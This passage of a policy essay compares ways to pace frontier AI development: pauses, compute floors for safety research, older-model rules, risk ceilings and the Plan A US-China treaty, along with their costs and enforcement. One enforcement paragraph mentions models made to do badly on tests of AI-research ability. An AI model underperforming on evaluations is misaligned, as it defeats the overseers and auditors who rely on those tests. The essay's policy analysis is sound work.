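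The AI Futures Project's example comes from its August proposals for pacing AI development, in which Lifland and colleagues set out four options for the US government to pursue alone.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, before AI is most dangerous |
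| Older models for AI research | Only AI trained at least nine months ago may help | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
| Risk threshold | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Someone has to estimate the risk |

The pause is a stopgap, after which the government would choose either compute floors or older models. Under the floors, companies would have to publish their safety research, including most of the code. Auditors wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used its safety compute to improve its models would be sharing the results with its competitors.

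Lifland and colleagues consider the risk threshold the best option if regulators can run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. This brings back the problems of averaging, since one high estimate can outweigh the others. If three equally weighted assessors put the risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent a month, the average is about 1.9 percent and the company has to slow down, although two of the three would have let it continue.

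The case for the rule about older models depends less on a takeoff forecast. The rule slows a fast takeoff a great deal, but using a nine-month-old model hardly holds a company back if AI does little to speed up research. Someone who expects bottlenecks could therefore accept the rule as a precaution in case they are wrong.

Gan's results are less favourable to that rule. Gan tested the options under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and danger, and readjusted each option for each set. The next table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, compared with full speed.

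| Rule | Least favourable assumptions | Most favourable assumptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pause, with the freed compute used for safety | −21 | −68 |
| Compute floors | −15 | −71 |
| Older models for AI research | +12 | −36 |
| Risk ceiling | +24 | −74 |

The risk ceiling has both the best and the worst result in the table. It delays development mostly near the end of takeoff, when each extra month is another month of operating a very dangerous model. A government that cared most about the worst case would choose the pause, with the freed compute going to safety research. Lifland and colleagues would also like to allow safety research during a pause, but worry that auditors couldn't reliably tell it apart from capabilities work.

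If safety research achieved nothing, even the compute floors would raise the risk, by 5.4 points, because companies would spend longer operating each dangerous model. A year-long pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, but only because compute builds up during the pause and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster. Gan assumes that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how quickly the company takes it. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, the pause could raise the risk too.

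### Does Plan A depend on its authors' forecast?

The same problem is much larger in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project that recommends a policy called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in their announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement, and they call Plan A the least bad plan they know of.

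The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would control the supply of new chips and find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones. They would move these to data centres that each side could inspect, and jointly raise a limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

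Chips would keep accumulating all this time. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could last two weeks. In 2040 it could take less than a day.

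Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what would have happened without the plan. Someone who already expects a catastrophic takeoff loses little if a collapse speeds it up. But if bottlenecks would have prevented a fast takeoff, the plan could cause one by removing the shortage of chips.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the risk of catastrophe without Plan A is 75 percent if takeoff would be fast and 10 percent if bottlenecks would prevent that. With Plan A, the risk is 5 percent if the agreement holds and 95 percent if it collapses. If the agreement has an 80 percent chance of holding, the overall risk with Plan A is 23 percent, and the plan is safer as long as the chance of a fast takeoff is above 20 percent. If the agreement has only a 50 percent chance of holding, the overall risk is 50 percent, and the plan is safer only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 62 percent.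 People who share the AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast could therefore still reject the plan because they have less faith in treaties.

The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them in response to cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would have to detect the cheating within days and then accept the loss of its own data centres, along with most of its factories and robots.

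Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. This version relies less on the takeoff forecast, and less could go wrong if the agreement fails. However, better software may be harder to monitor than bigger models, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

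### What would people lose by waiting?

Alexander supports Plan A but also thinks that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. He writes that if AI brings only modest improvements in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything".

Economists usually weigh such losses with expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner do this in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) for scenarios ranging from human extinction to extreme abundance. They find that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing transformative AI.

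A simpler calculation shows what drives answers of this kind. Suppose AI will either kill everyone or make everyone c times as rich, and people value a year of life at six times what they now consume in a year. The value of a year is then:

u(c) = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

The number γ sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes 6 + ln c. People should accept the gamble if the probability of extinction is below 1 − 6/u(c). The last column of the next table assumes that AI also doubles people's remaining years of life.

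| γ | 10 times richer | 100 times richer | 10 times richer, twice the years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 28% | 43% | 64% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 54% |

If γ is 2 or 3, almost no amount of money makes up for a much higher risk of death, because extra money soon adds little to people's well-being. Longer lives change the answer far more than money does. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate of the risk of AI takeover this century from Samotsvety, a forecasting group, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. For a tenfold gain in wealth alone, someone who accepts the 25 percent estimate should take the gamble if γ is 1 and refuse it if γ is 2.

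Pacing AI development means forgoing much less than giving up AI would. With γ at 2 and 40 years left to live, a year's delay in becoming ten times richer is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by about a third of a percentage point. The stronger objection is that AI might have saved people who die during the delay. A little under 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if AI could have saved them all, the delay would have to lower the risk by roughly another percentage point. The AI Futures Project expects about a year of pacing to lower it by 35 percentage points. If that is even roughly right, the lost benefits are a weak argument against pacing, but they are a strong one if safety research achieves little in the extra time.

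In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments do not have to make this trade-off yet. They recommend avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well later, which is close to Prepare in the decision table.

### Rivals, incumbents and enforcement

The most common political objection is that China would overtake the United States. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at only four to eight months. They think China would need about a year to catch up if the American frontier stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. They add that American companies can't yet protect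 their models from foreign governments, so racing faster might only give China better models to steal.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over research, more chips mean more researchers. This advantage holds whether or not labour can replace compute, since the same chips can run both AI researchers and their experiments. But it could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies didn't. A government that relies on it should therefore track the compute ratio as closely as the models.

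China might also slow down if the United States did, but the early signs are poor. The Chinese experts Qi quotes in the state-run *Global Times* see both the American calls for a slowdown and the opposition to them as ways to contain China. Their comments are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private, but they suggest that it wouldn't see an American slowdown as a friendly gesture.

The heads of some leading AI companies support a slowdown, which raises the suspicion that pacing would protect them from competition. Whether it would do so depends on the rule. A limit on capability holds back the leaders while others catch up, and Plan A deliberately allows dozens of companies to do so. Compute floors protect incumbents more if they also apply to smaller companies. Five percent of a giant's compute could be more than a new company's entire supply. The government could reduce this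 problem by exempting companies well behind the frontier, but it would then have to watch for any that suddenly catch up.

Limits on developing AI are harder to enforce than limits on using it. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, accepts that governments can regulate AI in areas such as hiring and medical diagnosis, but treats frontier development as a separate problem. Under compute floors, a company could pay a customer to generate training data and then buy the data back. It could also make its models do badly on tests of their ability to do AI research. Lifland and colleagues would ban purchases of AI-generated data, place auditors inside the companies and protect whistleblowers.

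These measures could work for compute, because auditors can count chips and check what they are running. A risk ceiling is much harder to enforce, because nobody can measure the hazard directly and a company can always find an expert whose estimate is below the limit. Lifland and colleagues want the government to start with trials, including a rule that companies use 5 to 20 percent of their compute for published safety research. They reason that at 5 percent, little would go wrong even if companies secretly used all of that share to make AI more capable. Auditors would also learn which evasions they could catch.
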